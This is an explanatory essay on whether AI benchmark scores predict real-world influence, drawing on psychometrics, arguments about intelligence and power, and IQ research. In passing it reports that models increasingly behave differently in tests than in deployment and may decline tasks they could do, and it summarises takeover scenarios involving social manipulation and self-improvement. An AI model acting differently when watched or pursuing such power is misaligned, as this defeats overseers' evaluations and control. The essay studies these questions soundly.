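# Do AI capability scores predict real-world influence?

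## Scores, influence and what it means for one to predict the other

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a new model, and customers, journalists and governments read them as a guide to what the model could do in the world. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on that reading. Its *Recital 111* says that benchmarks for identifying models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole market or society, should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of that risk. But a model can score very well on a benchmark and affect nobody, so finding out whether scores predict real-world effects takes evidence from outside the test.

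### What a capability score is

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Researchers do not observe the reasoning ability directly but infer it from the number of correct answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a general habit of reporting results as if the score and the capability were the same thing.

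A capability score is a number that summarises how well a system performs tasks, from one benchmark or from an average of several. Single benchmarks wear out, because once the leading models all score close to 100% the results no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In the notation of Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

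score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With α set to 1, a model level with the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch works backwards from the known results to the values of C, D and α that fit them best. One number can do this job reasonably well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

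Epoch AI points out that an index value is an abstract number until someone converts it back into expected benchmark results. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Each index weights capabilities by how often they come up in that field's real tasks, but it is still built from test results.

### Influence, and how to check a prediction of it

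Influence here means the ability to gain resources, to change what people believe or do, or to alter outcomes outside a test. Nobody has a measure of the whole, so researchers measure parts of it. To measure resources, they can record the profit of a business that an AI system runs, or the price it gets in a deal. To measure persuasion, they can ask for people's opinions before and after a conversation and report the shift in percentage points, or count how many people sign a petition or give money. Changed outcomes are the broadest category and include diagnoses, exam results and hours of work saved. A system can have one kind of influence without another. For example, a chatbot that shifts opinions on a tax may never earn anything.

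Psychologists have terms for how test scores relate to outside outcomes, developed mostly for school and job tests. The criterion is the outcome a score is meant to predict, such as a supervisor's rating of an employee a year after hiring. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts a criterion measured later or elsewhere.

The choice of criterion can determine whether a score predicts influence. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the usefulness of an AI system as a person's capability after using it minus their capability before. They allow "before" to mean either what the person could do before ever using the system or what they could do unaided at the same moment. Suppose a programmer works faster with an assistant but gradually becomes worse at working alone. For the same model with the same benchmark score, the effect is positive if we compare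 the programmer's assisted work with their unaided work that day, but negative if we compare their unaided work months later with what they could do before they first used the assistant.

The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how closely a score and an outcome go together. It ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of r gives the variance explained, the share of the spread in outcomes that goes along with the spread in scores. A correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

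If scores and outcomes jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a correlation of 0.3 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen models also has the better outcome about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.9, this rises to about 86%. Either correlation could exist without the score, or the ability behind it, causing the outcome. For example, a developer with a large budget may produce a high-scoring model and also market it heavily.

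Researchers have seldom run this kind of check on AI benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether scores on four popular common-sense benchmarks, and on reworked versions of each, predicted scores on eight other tasks that call for unstated everyday knowledge. It used 23 open-weight language models (models whose files anyone can download) with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, all well behind today's leading systems. WinoGrande, a benchmark about what ambiguous words refer to, ranked the models much as a task about characters with false beliefs did, with a correlation of 0.88. For a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, the correlation with the same task was only 0.35, and the variance explained fell from 78% to 12%.

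Correlations were weaker for most of the other criteria. On a task about what speakers imply without saying it, several were negative. Models moved six places on average between a benchmark's ranking and a task's ranking, and the two top-three lists shared, on average, about one model at best. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, no single correlation remained statistically significant, though 23 models is a small sample for so many controls. In a separate test, adding the commonsense scores improved predictions for unseen model families on a few tasks, including one on false beliefs. The criteria were themselves short tests with fixed answers, so a buyer has even less evidence about effects in the world than these figures suggest.

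### From a score to a changed outcome

A high score leads to influence only if the system succeeds at the task in real conditions, somebody uses it, and that use changes what would otherwise have happened.

Test results fail to carry over to real conditions for fairly well-understood reasons. One is that the tasks differ. Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Even good questions can be unrepresentative. A mathematics contest that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on its problems are a poor guide to work with larger numbers. Developers also train models towards the format of popular tests. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, in which models fix reported faults in existing code. Models improve faster at tasks like these than at, say, building a feature with a company's own libraries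 and conventions.

Behaviour can also change outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real deployment. A system may decline a task it could do, and a capability score may miss that unwillingness.

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which good test results did not bring usefulness in practice. In one, a widely deployed hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases and raised alarms for 18% of patients, despite strong results in internal validation. It was a prediction model rather than a chatbot, but the problem is the same. Because they looked specifically for failures, their list is good evidence that a model can test well without being useful, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

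How much an AI system is used depends on price, law, habit and who has access, and benchmarks measure very little of that. The relevant quantity is exposure, meaning how many people or decisions a system reaches and for how long. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a narrower quantity, reach, which is the number of people who interact directly with a model, for instance registered users who send it more than a set number of requests in a month. They leave out people who only read an article the model wrote, on the grounds that otherwise every internet user would count. Exposure includes those readers, so it is harder to measure.

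The people who use the system then have to act differently as a result. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses misinformation as an example. Testers can establish that a model produces false statements, but whether anyone believes those statements depends on who is reading and on whether the application labels its output. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors such as the presence of trusted fact-checkers. The paper treats the model, its users and the wider society as layers that affect each other and that researchers can study at the same time, so a one-way chain is a simplification. Most of the safety evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues found, up to October 2023, looked only at the model.

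Even when each stage in the chain strongly predicts the next, the score may predict the final outcome only weakly. Suppose that each stage depends linearly on the one before it and on no other, and that each of the three pairs of neighbouring stages has a correlation of 0.7, which is high for social science. The correlation between the score and the final outcome is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the score explains roughly 12% of the variance in outcomes.

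### Generations, contemporaries and amounts

People who say that scores predict influence may mean that newer generations of models have more influence than older ones. They may mean that among models available at the same time, those with higher scores have more influence. Or they may mean that a given score brings a given amount of influence, so one could work out the amount from the score. Evidence for one of these claims can give no support to the others.

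| Invented model | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Older A | 30 | 12 |
| Older B | 35 | 10 |
| Older C | 40 | 11 |
| Newer D | 70 | 32 |
| Newer E | 75 | 30 |
| Newer F | 80 | 31 |

Across all six models, the correlation is about 0.97, and the score appears to explain 94% of the variance in outcomes. Within each generation, however, the correlation is −0.5. A straight line fitted to all six points implies that F, which scored 80, should beat D, which scored 70, by almost 5 units, but F does 1 unit worse.

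Nearly all of the 0.97 comes from the difference between the two groups, which have average scores of 35 and 75 and average outcomes of 11 and 31. The example therefore supports the claim about generations as a description, but it does not show that higher scores caused the higher outcomes. Anything else that changed between the generations, such as better tools or a lower price, could also have produced this pattern. The 0.97 does not help someone choose between D, E and F.

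The correlation of −0.5 also doesn't show that higher-scoring models do worse, because three models are too few to tell. With three evenly spaced scores and three evenly spaced outcomes, every possible ordering gives a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

Even with many more models, the correlation between scores and outcomes would usually look weaker among models from the same period than when models from different periods are pooled. A correlation shrinks when researchers observe only a narrow band of scores, an effect called range restriction. The leading models of one season have similar scores, while everything else that affects an outcome (the instructions, the user, luck) varies as much as ever and obscures the small differences. A model with half the score might still do far worse, but it is not in the sample. Employers have the same problem because they see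 job performance only for the applicants they hired, and psychologists use formulas to try to correct for it.

The claim about amounts is the hardest to support. Suppose D, E and F had reached twice as many people and their outcomes had doubled, to 64, 60 and 62. Each model would have had twice the influence, but their scores would be the same, the pooled correlation would still be about 0.97, and the correlation among the newer models would still be −0.5. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that a biased model need not be at the technological frontier to shift public opinion, because a slant that hardly matters in one conversation could add up over millions. They present this as a threat model and don't measure the effect, but the arithmetic is sound.

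Lewis adds that scores are better at ranking models than at measuring the gaps between them. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would say 50% better. A ranking can be right even if the test is only loosely connected to what people care about, while a claim about size needs a connection close to a law of nature. Combining benchmarks into an index does not help much, because the distances between models then depend on the S-shaped curve that the index's designers assumed. This seems right, and it does not undermine the claims about generations and contemporaries, which need only a ranking. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, recommends using data on usage and economic impact instead, which arrive later and are harder to collect but are generally more meaningful.

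Each case in which a score seems to predict influence, or fails to, raises four questions. Was the predictor one benchmark, an index, or only the fact that one model was newer than another? What outcome was it supposed to predict, and did anyone observe that outcome outside a test? How strong was the relation, both across generations and among models released around the same time? What else affected the result, such as the instructions, the tools, the model's willingness, the people it interacted with, or how many of them it reached?

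## Arguments over whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Writers argued over whether smarter machines would be more powerful long before anyone could score AI systems on a common index. Most had in mind hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, and they wrote about intelligence and power rather than scores and influence. The dispute still matters for benchmarks because, if intelligence itself brings little power, even a perfect test of it will predict influence poorly.

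### Intelligence as the source of other advantages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence brings power. Five million years ago, he wrote, the successful animals had claws, shells or venom, while the ancestors of humans had soft fingers too weak to break a tree. An observer would have found it absurd that their descendants would melt metal or manipulate DNA, since nothing in their bodies was hot enough or small enough. They did so by thinking of ways around these limits. For the same reason, Yudkowsky expects that an intelligent machine would not need a robot body to affect the world.

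People often object that success takes charisma, money or weapons as well as intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that they are thinking of book-learning, as in the chess grandmaster who can't get a date. He points out that charisma also comes from the brain, and that humans invented both guns and money. This is a good reply to people who equate intelligence with passing exams, but a weaker one to people asking which individuals will have the guns or money, because a clever child doesn't become rich just by belonging to the species that invented money.

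The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) breaks intelligence down into six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI systems, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Each brings resources. For instance, economic productivity earns money that can buy hardware and services, and social manipulation recruits human helpers. Each can also lead to the others. A system good at AI research could build the social skills it lacks, and one good at strategy could get itself into a position where human programmers want to improve it.

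Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of his book. The book's takeover scenario also assumes that the system has no peers yet. A model that leads its nearest competitor by two points on an index meets neither condition.

Bostrom did not think that a test score would reveal the power that intelligence brings. IQ scores tell us something about people because researchers know roughly how the scores correlate with school results and job performance. If an AI system had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know from that score what it could do, and it might just have very efficient tricks for answering typical test questions. One can therefore believe that intelligence brings power and still doubt that test scores predict it.

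### Power by definition

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their mathematical version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could generate, and simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion.

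If power means the ability to achieve goals in many settings, greater intelligence brings greater power by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. MIRI accepted this in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, its reply to a critical review of Bostrom's book, where it called the link "trivial" for anyone who uses "intelligence" to mean a specific kind of power.

Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, Υ, is a weighted average, so an agent with a higher score can do worse in the environments that matter. Suppose there are two environments, a puzzle that takes 2 bits to describe (weight 1/4) and a market that takes 6 (weight 1/64). Agent A earns a reward of 0.8 in the puzzle and 0.1 in the market, while Agent B earns 0.7 and 0.9. A's total is about 0.202 and B's about 0.189, so A counts as more intelligent even though B earns nine times as much in the market. With equal weights,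 B would score much higher. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects that justification.

The formula also gives every agent the same starting position in each environment, which real people and AI systems never have. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes offering a looser version of the definition in conversation. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power. Legg and Hutter can avoid this result because a president's office belongs to the environment, not the agent. But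 their measure then can't be used to predict who will have power in the real world, where only some people start with an office.

If intelligence is defined more narrowly, for example as skill at reasoning and solving problems, a test could measure it without also measuring power. It is then an empirical question whether more intelligence brings more power to someone who starts from a given position in this world.

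### From species to individuals

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both begin with the fact that humans, the most intelligent species, dominate the others. They infer that a machine more intelligent than humans should be more powerful still.

This is only one piece of evidence about intelligence in general. The computer scientist Ernest Davis offers another in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the review that MIRI answered. He argues that brains grew enormously in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to humans as humans stand to mice, and Davis asks what happens if the relationship is more like that of an elephant to a mouse. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, similarly notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that elephants do not rule gnats.

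Even human power may not come from individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over thousands of years. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a similar point in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*: Newton need not have been cleverer than Archimedes, but he had far more earlier work to build on. They estimate that economic output has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, with no improvement in human brains.

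One decent reply is that culture itself requires a certain kind of mind. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that Stone Age humans had already spread over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. So some mental difference mattered before writing, science or markets existed, though it may have been a talent for language or for sharing intentions rather than for solving problems alone.

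The other reply is that people are too alike to show what intelligence can do. Yudkowsky holds that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny next to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis agrees. If so, intelligence and power could be strongly related, but comparisons among people would hide this because they cover too narrow a range of intelligence. Grace doubts that the range of human performance is so narrow. In chess, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best human players from the worst, while rough guesses put the gap between random moves and amateur play at 400 to 2,800. Computers took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur play to beating the world champion. Chess is only one game, but it suggests that "slightly better than a person" can describe a wide range of ability.

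Even if humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, the most intelligent humans may not have any special power over other people. Similarly, capability scores can rise with outcomes across generations of AI models but not among models of the same generation. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him. Patel also cites research finding that individual IQ is only modestly related to income, while average IQ is strongly related to national outcomes. If AI follows this pattern, better models will make the societies and companies that use them more powerful, but the best model will not necessarily have much power of its own.

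### Authority, adoption and unpredictability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to the word "intelligence" and, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), replace it with two concepts, capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that power need not increase too, because people decide what a system may do. For example, an organisation can give an AI agent access only to the files and accounts that a task requires, and audit what it does with them.

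They also expect AI to affect society slowly, because someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners got little benefit from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Law adds further delay where mistakes are dangerous, as when the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates this as a long causal chain between capability and impact.

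This is a strong argument about timing, but it is less clear that it limits how much power AI will eventually have. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, accepts the points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption but still concludes that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology. Electricity also spread slowly, and it eventually had large effects.

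Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe humans are already close to the best performance that chance allows.

Grace thinks a person's power depends heavily on what society permits them to have, such as a job, an audience, property and the right to vote. AI systems may have none of these, and they do not get richer by working well if their owners keep the earnings. People may also prefer a less capable tool if they cannot predict what a more capable agent will do. Grace sees little sign that cognitive ability overwhelms advantages such as property or an audience among people, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

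Barak and Edelman distinguish tasks by how long it takes to judge the result. A programmer can test software as soon as it is finished, but a company may need ten years to assess a ten-year strategy. They expect AI to excel at tasks with quick results and to have a much smaller advantage in long-range strategy, because the world is close to chaotic and small differences grow until the details become unpredictable. Sophisticated forecasts beat simple rules of thumb over short periods, but their advantage shrinks as the period lengthens.

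Extra ability could bring little benefit when errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster who starts with data a thousand times more accurate can predict only about 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand (2^10 is 1,024).

Barak and Edelman argue that processing information is not the key to leadership. They cite Swedish army test scores, which were lower on average for chief executives than for doctors. If processing information were the key, they say, chief executives would come from the very top of the range. This evidence is suggestive, but it cannot show how a leader with far greater ability than any human would perform.

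However, power may not require long forecasts. An investor who wins 51% of even bets has little advantage on a single bet, but has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets of equal size. Similarly, a system that was slightly better at many short tasks could become rich without a long-term plan. This fits Barak and Edelman's view of where AI will be strong, but it weakens the inference from "no advantage in long-range strategy" to "no great advantage in power". The investor does need permission to trade, starting money and rivals who don't improve.

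### Copying, speed and automated research

An AI system need not remain an individual, which gives people who expect intelligence to bring power a good answer to the story of Alice and Bob. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with enough hardware can run many copies at once. One reader replied to Patel that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share its memories. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A hundred thousand copies of a very able model would not be limited to what one brilliant individual can add. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

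If an AI system can be copied, its power depends on how many copies someone can afford to run. Grace treats total cognitive labour as the important quantity, arguing that AI systems that together slightly exceeded von Neumann could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Benchmarks usually test one system on one task at a time, so they don't measure total cognitive labour.

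MIRI's second answer concerns speed. Davis had objected that running faster only saves time, because a slower machine could eventually do the same things. MIRI replied that saving time is the advantage to worry about. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a human would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI admits that if a discovery needed a new particle accelerator, building it could delay the discovery more than the thinking would.

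The benefit of faster thinking depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a research project takes ten years, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, the project still takes four years, making it only 2.5 times as fast. If waiting took up just 1% of the time, the project would become nearly 100 times as fast. AI's influence could therefore grow much sooner in software than in drug development, which involves more waiting, even with identical gains in ability.

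AI research is the most important case, because its product is better AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on reinvesting cognitive gains to produce more of them. Suppose an improvement of 10 units lets a system find another 5, which lead to 2.5, and so on. The total never exceeds 20. If each improvement instead leads to one that is 20% larger, the sequence runs 10, 12, 14.4 and keeps growing until something else stops it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what could happen if technological development were compressed into years or months. Barak and Edelman suspect that the need for more hardware and data would limit the gains from a system rewriting its own software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very fast progress in methods would still have to pass through products, adoption and institutions.

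The sceptics' best answer to all three arguments is that other people will be using AI to improve too. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Both have the benefits of copying, speed and automated research, so the AI-run company gains only from letting an AI choose the strategy, and they expect that gain to be small. Grace adds that the balance may not change when both sides improve. For example, brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

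This answer depends on people continuing to add something useful, which they no longer do in chess. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since much stronger programs arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human in such a team can now do little better than defer to the program. They think few important real-world tasks are like chess in this respect, but that prediction could prove wrong.

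### What each view predicts for AI models

None of these writers was making predictions about leaderboards, so applying their views to current models takes some inference.

On Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's view, successive generations of models should gain influence in many areas at once as their general ability increases, with much faster growth if models begin to improve AI research. Small differences between models released around the same time need not matter much, but they would matter more if the leading system could use its lead to get further ahead. This view would be hard to defend if successive generations became far more capable and were free to act, but still did not gain money or become more persuasive.

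If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, influence will rise across generations of AI models, but with a delay and faster in some uses than others, since a company can try out a writing assistant more easily than a new way of diagnosing patients. Among models of the same generation, a weaker one built into a popular product could easily have more influence than a stronger one that few people use. A sudden jump in influence after each release, before anyone had built new products or changed how they worked, would be evidence against their view.

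Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that higher scores should go with better results on tasks with quick feedback, both across model generations and among models of the same generation. The relation should weaken as plans get longer and involve more people. Barak and Edelman count choosing investments for next week as a short-term goal and setting a company's strategy for the next decade as a long-term one. Running a business for several months falls somewhere between the two.

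Grace argues that newer generations of AI systems can greatly increase what society produces while their owners collect most of the proceeds. Among systems of the same generation, a small advantage in ability may matter less than money, allies or legal standing. Direct contests could be an exception, because being slightly better than an opponent can be enough to win.

An experiment that gives two models the same money, tools and permissions removes many of the obstacles that Narayanan, Kapoor and Grace describe. If a much stronger model still gains no more power than a weaker one, that is evidence against a general link between intelligence and power. If it gains much more, sceptics can fairly question how often competitors outside a laboratory have equal resources and permissions.

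## What human intelligence tests predict about work, income and leadership

Some writers on intelligence and power cite evidence from intelligence tests. Patel mentions the modest relation between IQ and income, and Barak and Edelman mention the army test scores of Swedish chief executives. Psychologists have gathered such evidence for about a century. It compares people with one another, which makes it a closer parallel to comparing AI models released in the same year than the argument from human dominance over other animals.

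### Job performance and the dispute over range restriction

Employers use cognitive tests because they hope that people who reason well will also work well. To check, researchers calculate the correlation between people's test scores and their job performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. Psychologists call this correlation a validity coefficient.

The best-known estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance is 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, which made up over 60% of jobs in the United States. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports this figure from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering more than 32,000 employees in 515 civilian jobs. The same analysis found correlations of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely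 unskilled ones.

The researchers reached 0.51 by adjusting the observed correlation upwards twice. The first adjustment corrects for supervisors' errors of judgement, which make the observed correlation weaker than the real one. Researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which they estimate from how closely two supervisors agree about the same employee. With a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes about 0.32.

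The second adjustment deals with range restriction among the people hired. For employers who hired on the test alone, the correction is

r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and r' is the estimate for everyone who applied. The ratio u is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If the two groups are equally varied, u is 1 and the correction changes nothing. If r is 0.25 and u is 1.5, r' is 0.375 divided by about 1.04, or 0.36. Starting from the 0.32 that already allows for unreliable ratings, the same u gives roughly 0.45.

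Most studies lack the data to calculate u, and the dispute began with this problem. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain it in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), and more technically in a 2022 paper. Some researchers test applicants and later measure how well those hired do the job. They know the spread of scores in both groups, so they can calculate u. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses tested people who already had the job, so the researchers had no applicants to compare them with. Meta-analysts usually averaged u over the studies that reported it and applied that average to the rest.

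Sackett and colleagues argue that this made the correction much too large. A company that gives its current staff a new test almost always hired them on other grounds, such as interviews, earlier tests and managers' impressions, which may correlate only weakly with the new scores. If so, the staff's scores vary nearly as much as the applicants' would have, and u is close to 1. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the restriction is serious only if the new test correlates at about 0.7 or more with whatever the company used to hire and the company took about one applicant in ten or fewer.

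Suppose ten studies all observe a correlation of 0.25, and u is 1.5 in two of them and 1 in the other eight. Applying 1.5 to all ten gives 0.36. Correcting only the two that need it gives an average of about 0.27, so most of the increase to 0.36 came from using the wrong u for the other eight.

Sackett and colleagues left out the correction where they had no sound basis for estimating u. They estimate a correlation of 0.31 between cognitive test scores and job performance, which means the scores account for about 10% of the variance in performance, compared with 26% under the older estimate. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 67% under the older estimate.

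The psychologists Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can matter even in studies of current staff. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, but think the conditions required are too extreme to be typical. Their argument against using a single u for every study is convincing, though leaving out the correction also amounts to choosing a value for u, namely 1, so 0.31 may be somewhat too low. Sackett and colleagues say they prefer an underestimate to an overestimate.

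Griebe and colleagues pooled 113 studies from this century and found an even lower average correlation between test scores and job performance, 0.16 before corrections and 0.23 after. They suggest that manufacturing jobs, which dominated the older data, have become less common, and that good performance now includes more teamwork. If they are right, part of the decline comes from employers counting more things as good work, and the tests may measure reasoning as well as ever.

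Tests and interviews designed for a particular job predict job performance better than general ones. Sackett and colleagues estimated a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers planned questions about the job, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for samples of the work itself. When they combined six common predictors, dropping the cognitive test lowered the combined validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. With the older estimates, dropping the test would have lowered it from 0.66 to 0.46.

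A correlation of 0.31 can still be worth a lot of money to an employer. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the yearly gain per hire, compared with hiring at random, by multiplying the test's validity, the standard deviation of output in dollars, and the average test score of those hired, measured in standard deviations above the applicants' mean. They put the standard deviation of output at 40% of salary or more, which is at least $16,000 in a job that pays $40,000. If an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, their average score is about 0.8. Using the $16,000 figure, the gain is then about $6,500 a year at a validity of 0.51 and $4,000 at 0.31.

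### Best effort and everyday work

Even within one job, how well cognitive tests predict performance may depend on whether researchers measure what people can do or what they usually do. Maximum performance is what someone achieves when trying as hard as possible, and typical performance is their average over a long period. In the US Army's Project A, a large research programme of the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as fixing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each correct step. Most people will do their best for a short time while being watched, but over months their results also depend on how hard they choose to work. Sackett and colleagues therefore expect cognitive tests to predict maximum performance better than typical performance.

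The distinction between everyday and best performance goes back to a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli. They measured how many items each cashier processed per minute in ordinary work, in four separate weeks. Speeds in different weeks had an average correlation of 0.80, and the four weeks together had a reliability of 0.95, so some cashiers were consistently faster than others. But their everyday speed was only weakly related to how fast they worked when asked to do their best. Noise in the everyday measure cannot explain this weak relationship, because the measure was so reliable. A manager who used a short speed trial to choose cashiers who would keep queues short could easily have picked the wrong people.

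### Education, income and wealth

Money and rank are closer to influence than job performance is, and the sociologist Tarmo Strenze has pooled the evidence on both. His *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015) includes a 2007 meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, which test people first and record their success years later. The best of these studies tested people before age 19 and measured their success after 29, so their careers could not have affected their scores.

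In those studies, test scores had a correlation of 0.56 with education, 0.45 with occupational status and 0.23 with income, after corrections for unreliable measurement. The income figure comes from 15 samples with 29,152 people. Scores account for about 31% of the variance in education but only 5% of the variance in income. Strenze did not need the disputed correction for range restriction, because the meta-analysis left out studies limited to a single employer, a single occupation or college students.

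The correlation of 0.23 between test scores and income is low, but it is higher than the correlations for an index of parents' education, occupation and income (0.18) and for school performance (0.09). Test scores had almost no correlation with income among people aged 20 to 24 (0.01), but the correlation was 0.31 by the late thirties. Many able people in their early twenties are still studying or have only just started work, so a researcher who measured their income then would conclude that ability hardly mattered.

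None of this establishes that intelligence causes success. Strenze describes three explanations: intelligent people may solve life's problems better, a good home may raise both scores and success, or schools and employers may select people based on the scores. Studies that control for the parents' education, occupation and income generally still find that test scores predict success, so family background can't fully explain the link. The third explanation is harder to rule out, because if a university admits people based on their scores, the scores will predict who gets a degree even if they measure nothing useful.

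Wealth, which is what a person has accumulated, is a better measure of the resources they command than yearly income. Zagorsky (2007) examined both in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich*, using a long-running survey of Americans. The 7,403 participants had taken an aptitude test for the US armed forces and were around 40 or older by the 2004 interviews. Macmillan's *Smart and rich*, a textbook figure that reprints the study's scatterplot, gives a correlation of 0.30 between test score and income. With other factors held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. A 30-point difference, the gap between an average person and someone in the top 2%, would correspond to about $7,000 to $18,500 a year.

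Zagorsky found no such relation between intelligence and wealth. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), people of below-average intelligence were about as wealthy as higher scorers in similar circumstances. High scores also did not reliably protect people from financial trouble. The share who had reached the limit on a credit card was 7.7% among people with an IQ of 75 or below, 12.1% at an IQ of 90 and 5.4% at 115, above which it rose again. Zagorsky suggested that high scorers save less of what they earn, but could not tell from the data whether this was true.

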